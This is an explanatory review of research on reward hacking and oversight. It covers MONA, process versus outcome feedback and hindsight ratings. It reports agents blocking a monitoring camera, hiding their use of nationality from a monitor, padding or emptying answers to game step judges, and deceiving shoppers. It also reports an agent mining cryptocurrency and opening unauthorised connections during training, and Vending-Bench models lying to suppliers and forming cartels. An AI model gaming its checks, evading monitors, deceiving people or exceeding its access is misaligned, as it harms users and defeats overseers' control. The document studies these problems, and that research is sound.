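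About three months after the paper first appeared, Farquhar and colleagues revised it and reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score in one experiment, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. Avoiding a penalty can't explain the secrecy in this run. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality in such decisions, and that this habit limited what it tried during training.

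Researchers often warn that penalising visible misconduct teaches an agent to hide it. This result is uncomfortable for developers because rewarding outcomes produced hidden misconduct even without such a penalty.

### A camera that the agent can block

The third task, Camera Dropbox, used a much simpler agent instead of a language model so the researchers could study longer episodes. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and is meant to push one of them into a hole. It earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole.

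The researchers' true reward was +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Before step penalties, blocking the camera earns a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, while the intended behaviour earns 1 on both.

This task let the researchers vary the optimisation horizon, M, one step at a time, from 1 (pure MONA) to 50 (the whole episode). An action's credit consists of the rewards from the next M steps and the overseer's approval, which replaces all later rewards. This method cuts off later rewards completely, whereas discounting reduces them gradually. The researchers calculated the approval as the reward an agent would go on to earn if it pushed in only one box.

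When the horizon M was 1, the agent behaved as intended. As M grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack takes the fewest steps. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera wherever it started. The task and the rewards stayed the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the horizon can determine whether an agent learns to tamper with its oversight.

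Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers added random noise to the approval. With a noisier overseer, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it was both competent and honest. Lindner told Filan this range was something like 5 to 15 steps. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it was less prone to hacking than with very noisy approval.

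The safe range also depended on how complicated the hack was. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. Developers usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

Random mistakes are fairly harmless because they rarely favour the same wrong action every time. Lindner told Filan that a consistent bias could be a bigger problem if it happened to reward the first steps of a hack, although he didn't expect this to be common.

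In another test, the researchers used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. It stopped doing so in about as many training steps as an untrained network needed to learn the task with MONA. This shows that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer, however, nor does it always earn less. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small example with two paths, which rewards like these would produce:

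| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the upper path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path. Similarly, a hack's first step might happen to earn a high reward immediately, and a short horizon would not prevent that step. The researchers think this is unlikely for elaborate hacks, but they could not prove a general guarantee because of this possibility.

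### Why rewarding every step was not enough

Both language-model tasks had feedback on every step, even in ordinary training, but agents trained that way still hacked the reward. One judge scored the tests before the agent wrote any code, and another checked each summary before the agent made a decision.

Step feedback didn't help because ordinary training adds it to the later rewards. A summary that avoids the monitor's penalty and also makes the decision more accurate gets more total reward than one that only avoids the penalty. The agent therefore learns steps that look good to the judge and raise the final score in ways the judge can't detect. Even if the developer rewarded the shop's agent every evening, training would still credit Monday's forgery for Friday's profit.

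The term "process supervision" can hide this difference. Lindner told Filan that some researchers once used it for something very close to MONA, but that it now typically means rewarding individual steps while still training on their sum. A developer who says an agent had process supervision may therefore not have shortened the optimisation horizon.

Lindner also pointed out that ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA. People judge one response at a time, and the model usually learns from that judgement without any credit for how the conversation ends. Training agents on the results of long tasks removes this protection, probably without anyone having decided to remove it.

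### When approval depends on results

A short horizon wasn't enough either when the overseer based its approval on results. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on only one step at a time, and its own later decisions didn't affect the credit for its summaries. Even so, it quickly learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to use nationality.

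Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which they expect to become less safe as the approval depends more on results. From safest to least safe, they are:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rejects good plans that the overseer can't follow |
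| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Prevents only the hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish for real and looks at the result | Recreates ordinary training |

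Their main experiments used the method in the second row of the table. The order of the rows is a conjecture, and the only evidence for it comes from the loan variant.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out using outcome-based step credit as approval. Such credit would reward the shop's agent for taking a useful password, however short the horizon. Showing overseers the likely consequences of an action may help with other problems, such as flattery, but it weakens this protection.

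Filan noticed that an overseer with some foresight can, oddly, be more dangerous than one with none, because they can tell that a plan will make money but not that it will do so dishonestly. For example, the shop's agent might propose hiring an outside firm to collect debts, and the overseer could correctly predict that the firm will bring in money without knowing that it threatens people. An overseer who couldn't foresee the money would give the plan no special approval, while one who saw exactly how the firm would get it could reject the plan.

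Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought it unlikely when a person works through a plan step by step. That seems reasonable for simple plans, but less so for plans that rely on other companies or other AI agents, since the overseer may know what those companies or agents have been asked to achieve without knowing how they will do it.

### An overseer learned from data

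The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that no real developer could do, because it required a policy that already solved the task honestly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this calculation with an overseer that learns from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between their predictions.

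| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm what that data contains but do not replicate the full experiment. The third row comes from Heath's own training. That agent never hacked, but it also failed the task in about 88% of cases, and an agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to manage a more complicated hack.

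Heath's runs were also very short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. More training might have made the agent competent, or might have taught it to hack. Heath's overseer learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack. The result is therefore little evidence about MONA's safety with a realistic overseer, but it suggests that building a good overseer could be hard.

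### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, for example, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers removed the incentive for this by penalising long code, which worked because they knew what the hack looked like.

The size of a step is therefore an important choice. If a step is a whole day of the shop's business, the agent can redirect the emails and forge the invoices within a single step. If each email is a step, the overseer has to make far more judgements. Lindner advised Filan to choose the largest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, a developer might judge an agent's approach to a research task after an hour instead of judging the result after a day.

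The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because the reasons for it would surprise the people giving approval.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it sounds. Lee Sedol and the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they saw it, so strong players with time to think might have given it some approval. Lindner said research is similar, because recognising a good proposal is often easier than coming up with one. To measure the loss in performance, Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and seeing how far it could surpass that amateur.

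How much a developer loses by using MONA depends on how far they trust the reward. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In the shop, a surprising plan that raises the balance might be brilliant or fraudulent. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues suggest better monitoring rather than MONA. They would turn to MONA when developers can no longer trust themselves to notice what has gone wrong.

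### From two steps to a month

The language models in these experiments took two steps per episode, and the longest episodes, on the grid, had 50 steps, compared with 2,000 turns in the shop. Longer tasks give an agent more ways to set up a hack, which should make MONA more valuable, but they also make it harder for an overseer to judge what each step will contribute. The loan task avoided that difficulty because the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat nearly all the relevant facts in its summary, although nothing rewarded it for choosing them well. Summarising a thousand pages of company accounts would require much better approval from the overseer.

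The researchers also tried a longer task, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. Each agent was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead to this and MONA to prevent it. The agents did sometimes cooperate, and earned more when they did, but with ordinary training they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes.

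Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the project had aimed for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because language models were then much harder to train over many turns. Later papers have discussed the idea more often than they have tested it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a remedy for deception by agents, and warns that scoring only the final state leaves the steps before it unconstrained. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, leaves reward hacking over many turns to future work.

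In the three main tasks, the agents gained power only over the tests, summaries and cameras that determined their own scores. None of the tasks let them accumulate money or access, which would be a broader kind of power. The same reasoning should apply to a cash reserve or a stolen password, because acquiring either is an early step that brings reward later, but these experiments did not test this.

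Approval would also require many judgements in a long task. If an agent works continuously for 30 days and the overseer judges its work every hour, that makes 720 judgements, compared with one for outcome reward. A language model could make most of them cheaply, but the agent would then be training against a learned judge, which it might learn to fool within a single step. One reader who commented on the researchers' blog post worried that agents would do this and learn actions that look good but achieve nothing. Someone replied that the overseer could see the immediate result of each action, so that an agent that clicked the wrong link while booking a restaurant could earn approval for going back. This would catch many simple mistakes while keeping the final result out of the agent's reward.

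## Experiments on judging steps, results or later consequences

In MONA, an overseer judges each step before anyone knows its results. Before the name MONA existed, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this idea in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for the AI research organisation Ought. They said developers should supervise how a system works instead of what it achieves. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space.

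Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons to train on process rather than outcomes. Some results, such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, arrive too late to train on. And a capable system trained on a measure of success will eventually have an incentive to raise the measure by any means available. In one of their examples, an AI business adviser trained on outcomes learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. An adviser trained on process instead copies decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

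They conceded that training on results can almost always produce a higher score on any single measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced systems built from understandable parts.

*Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea from this essay to MONA. Later experiments on process supervision mostly test whether more frequent feedback helps, not whether developers should stop rewarding results.

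### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a DeepMind language model on school mathematics problems. In the outcome version, the model repeatedly wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right final answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

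The researchers also trained an outcome judge to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a step judge to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The step judge was trained on people's labels. In the table, "faulty reasoning" is the share of solutions with a right answer that contained at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
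|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating people, then outcomes | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitating people | Outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people | Step judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating people, then training against the outcome judge | Outcome judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating people, then training against the step judge | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

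The first two methods gave wrong answers about equally often, but the outcome-trained model reasoned badly more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

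The third row also complicates the usual reading of this experiment, because rewarding final answers made little difference to the reasoning of a model that had first imitated people's solutions. The model in the first row had seen only five worked examples, so its reasoning may have been bad from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outcome rewards leave faulty reasoning uncorrected than that they create it.

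More surprisingly, the outcome judge did about as well as the step judge. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the judge found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer.

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. The researchers warn against expecting this in other kinds of work. There, bad conduct can improve the result, for example when a forged invoice increases a shop's bank balance.

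Uesato and colleagues also treated each step as a separate episode when they trained the model against the step judge. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. As in MONA, an earlier step got no extra credit for later success. Uesato and colleagues already argued that this removes a reason to tamper with later feedback. For example, an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction might gradually change what they want into something easier to provide. School mathematics offers no such opportunity, so the experiment couldn't test the argument.

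### Selecting answers is easier than training on scores

Step labels looked much better in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study with harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers showed the labellers many wrong solutions that the current step judge had rated highly, since these would reveal its mistakes.

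The finished judge estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each rated 95% likely to be correct, would score about 0.6. When the judge chose one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct. It beat a judge trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

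The step judge also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. When choosing from 100 solutions to each question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The two judges had learned from different collections of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical collections, and step labels still produced better results.

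In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the judge picked among finished solutions, and the model that wrote them never learned from the judge's scores. Selection of this kind is much less likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses than training is. Suppose one solution in 100,000 contains a trick that earns a perfect score without solving the problem. Among 1,860 solutions, the most generated per problem in those experiments, the trick would appear on about 2% of problems. A training run that generates 256,000 solutions has about a 92% chance of producing the trick at least once, and would then reinforce it.

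OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. The results also didn't show how the step judge would perform in reinforcement learning. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the usual tests of step judges, which measure how well the judges find errors or rank solutions but don't try to produce solutions that exploit the judges.

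### What happens when models train against step judges

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a new step judge on the labels from the OpenAI study and used its scores as rewards. With the usual method, which adds up the rewards for all later steps, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5% to about 30% by update 80. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it.

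Suppose, as a simplified example, that the judge gives 0.9 to each sentence of planning and 0.6 to each correct line of working. A solution with one sentence of planning and four correct lines earns 3.3 in total. Ten sentences of planning alone earn 9, and twenty earn 18.

Cheng and colleagues instead rated a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding steps no longer raised the reward. Training now worked, and it reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers with about 30% as many updates. Final average scores were similar, at 49.3% with the step judge and 48.3% with checked answers.

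But the lowest-score rule still favours a response that avoids mistakes by leaving out the solution. In the example, a single sentence of planning scores 0.9, while the correct solution scores 0.6. After about 270 updates, the model in the real experiment began to exploit this kind of weakness, with replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all.

Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems largely prevented this, and the average score rose to 53.3%. This mixture scored 5 points higher than checked answers alone. Nearly all of that lead came from one test of 40 questions, although the mixture also did best with two other models. The usual method of adding up step rewards collapsed just as early with checked answers as without them.

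Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on very hard competition problems with only a step judge's score as the reward. They tried two judges, which failed in different ways:

| How the judge scored a solution | Reward during training | Highest accuracy or final result | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success after the last step | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but faulty reasoning |
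| Lowest score of any step | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" |

To see what the first judge was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from good reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

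Tiwari and colleagues had earlier tested a larger version of the same judge on ordinary solutions and found that rewording them usually changed its score by less than 0.1. Its scores seemed insensitive to style until a model was trained on them. The near-perfect rewards in that training show a flaw in the judge, but the low accuracy alone does not, because the problems were probably too hard for such a small model to learn to solve.

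How a developer counts steps can create further loopholes. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple calculations into many small steps to raise the share of correct ones. Under a different scoring rule, models put the entire solution into one step, so that a single favourable judgement earned full marks. Models also added a second problem to the answer, which the judge then graded instead of the real one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers kept repeating the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for correct results fell.

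Step judges can still be useful for training despite these failures. Models trained with the better-designed judge in *ScalePRM* did better at competition mathematics than models trained on known answers. For agents, outcome rewards still seem to be a valuable basis for training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on simulated household chores, agents trained with outcome rewards succeeded 74.2% of the time, compared with 28.1% for those trained with step-by-step guidance alone. When they used the guidance to redistribute the outcome credit among the steps, success rose to 86.3%.

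However, tying the reward to results mainly protects against nonsense such as "Happy Birthday", not against a forged invoice that raises the shop's balance. Penalising suspicious reasoning can also teach a model to hide it, as Farquhar and colleagues warn about monitoring in general.

### Customers who rate advice too soon

Feedback can also be worse when it comes earlier. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers and varied whether the shoppers rated the advice before or after learning how their purchase had turned out.

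Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper then bought one product or nothing. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and simulated what happened afterwards. This model also compared pairs of conversations, and the chatbot learned from its preferences.

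The researchers measured how well the shopper really did:

- −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement.
- 0 for buying nothing.
- For a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,200 when a suitable television was available for $900 scores 0.75.

When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, shoppers became happier as training went on, but their real results got worse. One chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. After training on ratings given in hindsight, it correctly said that none of them had it.

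| Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average real result (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69, giving almost no sign that one chatbot was misleading them. Once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

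The training that encouraged dishonesty may also have affected the model's performance on other tasks. On a test of recognising invented answers to questions, the original model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% after training on immediate ratings for shopping advice and 58% after training on hindsight ratings.

An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can change those expectations by lying. In the hindsight version, the simulation of what happens next doesn't include what the chatbot said about the products. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's claims can't make it more optimistic. Even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the consequences, the average result was positive, at 0.12.

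How far must hindsight look? Liang and colleagues derived a limit on the error from showing a judge only the next N steps. When comparing two policies, ignoring everything later changes the difference in their value by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where the rewards are per step. If they range from 0 to 1, keeping this limit below 0.1 takes 43 steps when γ is 0.9 and 687 when γ is 0.99. A shopper can find out whether a television has 8K resolution right away, but a shop owner might need to see months of consequences to judge a contract. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for tasks with many stages.

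### Why hindsight can both help and harm

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight ratings address the wrong problem for very capable agents. The ratings discourage single-step reward hacking, such as flattering or misleading a shopper, but they also make the reward depend on results again. That can bring back multi-step hacking, as it did in the loan task when the researchers based the judge's approval on results. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and find other ways to stop agents from misleading the judge.

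The two findings are compatible, because each kind of judgement can be wrong about a different kind of action. Suppose the shop's agent can take one of these actions, with values in thousands of dollars:

| Action | Value the owner expects | Balance it later adds | Real value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a sound contract, described honestly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sign a poor contract, described as a bargain | 8 | 2 | 2 |
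| Redirect the auditor's emails, to forge invoices later | 0 | 9 | −10 |

An owner who judges in advance rewards the false bargain most. An owner who waits to see the balance avoids that mistake but rewards the start of the fraud most. The first owner rewards the sound contract most if the agent never misleads them, and the second does so if the agent has no dishonest way to raise the balance.

The shopping experiment fits the second case because the chatbot could lie about a television's resolution but couldn't change it. In the loan task, the agent could raise its reward dishonestly by using nationality.

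Hindsight may have helped in the shopping experiment because it gave shoppers better information, rather than because their feedback came later. They learned whether the product met their requirement, which was already true or false when the chatbot gave its advice. A judge who could look up the product's features might have caught the lie immediately. Liang and colleagues didn't test such a judge, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of better information. If the information is what matters, a developer could keep the protection of foresight and give the overseer a way to check the agent's claims.

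### Four kinds of feedback compared

Before the results are in, an evaluator can judge whether a step or an answer looks good now (immediate judgement) or how useful it will be later (foresight judgement). A shopper's satisfaction mixes the two, since it depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out.

| Feedback | What it rewards | What it can miss | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
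| Immediate judgement | Work that looks correct or pleasing | Lies, padding and empty answers | Tiwari and colleagues for step judges, Liang and colleagues for advice |
| Final outcome | Whatever raises the measured result | Faulty reasoning and unacceptable methods | Uesato and colleagues for reasoning, Farquhar and colleagues for multi-step hacks |
| Hindsight judgement | Actions followed by consequences the judge likes | Dishonest ways of producing those consequences | Liang and colleagues for the benefit, the loan variant by Farquhar and colleagues for the harm |
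| Foresight judgement | Actions the judge expects to be useful | Good plans the judge can't follow, and false claims the judge believes | Farquhar and colleagues for the benefit, Liang and colleagues for expectations distorted by lies |

None of these experiments let a model build up money or access over a long task. If the shop's agent guessed a wholesaler's password, any of the four kinds of feedback could reward the guess unless a judge saw how the agent got in and penalized it.

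## Observations of large models in training and in long tasks

Controlled experiments can't show whether large models acquire money or access unasked when no researcher has set up the opportunity. Developers sometimes report incidents from their own training runs, and testing companies put finished models in charge of long tasks. Both kinds of evidence can help, but incident reports rarely explain why an agent acted as it did, and tests of finished models don't show which part of training caused the behavior.

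### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The clearest incident comes from *Let It Flow*, the report on the open-source agent ROME by a team working on Alibaba's cloud servers. The team was using reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on about 2,000 programming tasks of moderate difficulty, chosen from some 60,000 candidates. Automatic tests scored the finished work, and the team uploaded the test files only after the agent was done so that it couldn't read them in advance. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to stop the agent from affecting anything outside it.

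During training, an AI agent diverted some of the research team's processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorised outside connection that could have weakened the team's control. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They could see from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

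The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is a little confusing, because instrumental behaviour helps reach a goal and a side effect usually doesn't. The team also says that the agent wasn't told to take these actions and didn't need them to complete any task.

Reward could have selected for mining only if attempts that included it passed the tests more often than attempts that didn't. It's hard to see how they could have, since the tests checked the agent's work on the task and mined coins added nothing to the score. Mining may even have slowed that work down.

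The outside connection is less clear, because it might have made some programming tasks easier without being necessary, for example by giving the agent access to software that the sandbox blocked.

This would be much easier to settle if the team's account of the incident included how often attempts passed with and without these actions, and whether the actions became more common during training. The team does report that the violations followed no clear pattern over time. A habit that reward was strengthening should become more frequent, so this is slight evidence against selection, although firewall alerts are a crude way to measure a trend.

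The agent may instead have picked up the behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The team had already trained ROME on about 800 billion tokens of code, text and examples of agents at work, which presumably included material on mining and remote connections. Over a very large number of attempts, an agent will occasionally do something described in its training data, even if it serves no purpose. If the attempt happens to succeed, reinforcement learning could strengthen the behaviour for a while, as it can any irrelevant action.

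The incident is good evidence that a score can hide what an agent does along the way, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards produced a drive for resources. The team's first warning came from a firewall, not its training curves, and the firewall could catch only actions that sent suspicious traffic. The team might not have noticed an agent that copied a password file inside the sandbox.

The team responded by building training tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as editing protected system files, together with example solutions that avoid them.

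### A year of business scored on money

Mining had no obvious connection to ROME's score, but a model in *Vending-Bench 2* is told that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In another version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

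Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September 2026 and compares the new models with earlier ones. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This rules out most honest mistakes.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported |
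|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never joined a cartel |
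| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully |

The honest models came first and last in this group, so misconduct isn't necessary for a high score. But the models also differ in ability, so comparing them can't show how dishonesty would affect any one model's score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, might have earned even more by lying.

Individual cases suggest that lying to suppliers can save a good deal of money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false quote, which would save $350 on a thousand cans. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices for months, though it had worked with that distributor for about three weeks.

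If a developer used the final balance as the training reward, lies like the first one would tend to be rewarded, because the supplier couldn't check them. The test itself doesn't change a model's weights, but it shows that such lies are possible and that models trained in other ways tell them.

Most of this misconduct saves or earns money directly and doesn't build up power for later use. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one plan, from a single run, that comes closer to building power. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." A seller that controls its rival's stock has power in the ordinary sense, because it can influence the rival's prices for the rest of the year.

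The evidence on collusion is broader. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

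An earlier Claude model weakened its competitors in other ways. Futurism reported that it deliberately sent them to expensive suppliers, denied this months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

In at least one version of the Arena, each model could email complaints to its "management", according to the Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never acted. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it by one cent, and Opus 5's water sales fell to nothing overnight. Opus 5 decided not to report this. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

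The results show how these agents behave when complaints have no consequences, as is also the case in training that scores only the final balance. The results don't show how they would behave if management sometimes imposed the fine.

### Whether the instructions or the training are to blame

A model told that only its bank balance matters might lie because of that instruction, or because it learned during training to pursue whatever it is scored on by any means. Both could be true. A developer could fix the first cause by writing better instructions, but the second calls for a different remedy.

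Giving different models the same instructions helps to separate the two. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel every time it played in the Arena. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times, decided against it each time and joined no cartel. Both models had the same goal of a high balance, so that goal doesn't make a cartel inevitable. They faced different rivals, which might explain some of the difference, but the repeated refusals suggest that the model had changed too.

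Conduct and earnings don't change steadily in one direction from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and also earned less money. Fable 5, released about two weeks later, partly returned to the earlier models' conduct but also earned less than Opus 4.7. Among the GPT models, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol was the first to lie to suppliers, although GPT-6 Astra earned more without lying to them. These results don't fit a pattern in which more reinforcement learning always makes models both more profitable and more ruthless.

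Tests of finished models also can't show which part of training matters, because new versions differ from old ones in many ways at once. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training environments reward them for it. The controlled experiments on cheating make this plausible, but these tests can't confirm it.

The other useful comparison would give one model several sets of instructions. If the model lied just as often when told simply to run an honest business, the tendency would come from the model rather than the goal. The published results mostly compare different models. In one partial exception, Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud and it refused, so pressure from the test wasn't enough to produce every profitable kind of dishonesty.

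Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 drew the line at misconduct that would be easy to detect. Quiet price-fixing and false quotes are harder to catch than outright fraud. Training that penalised only detected misconduct could produce this pattern. So could learning from human writing, in which people generally treat a bluff in a negotiation as less serious than insurance fraud. The two explanations predict different behaviour when serious misconduct is very hard to detect, or when a trivial lie is sure to come out.

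### Models that recognise the test

Models may also behave differently because they recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. This makes its conduct harder to interpret, since a model that is dishonest with simulated customers may be honest with real ones.

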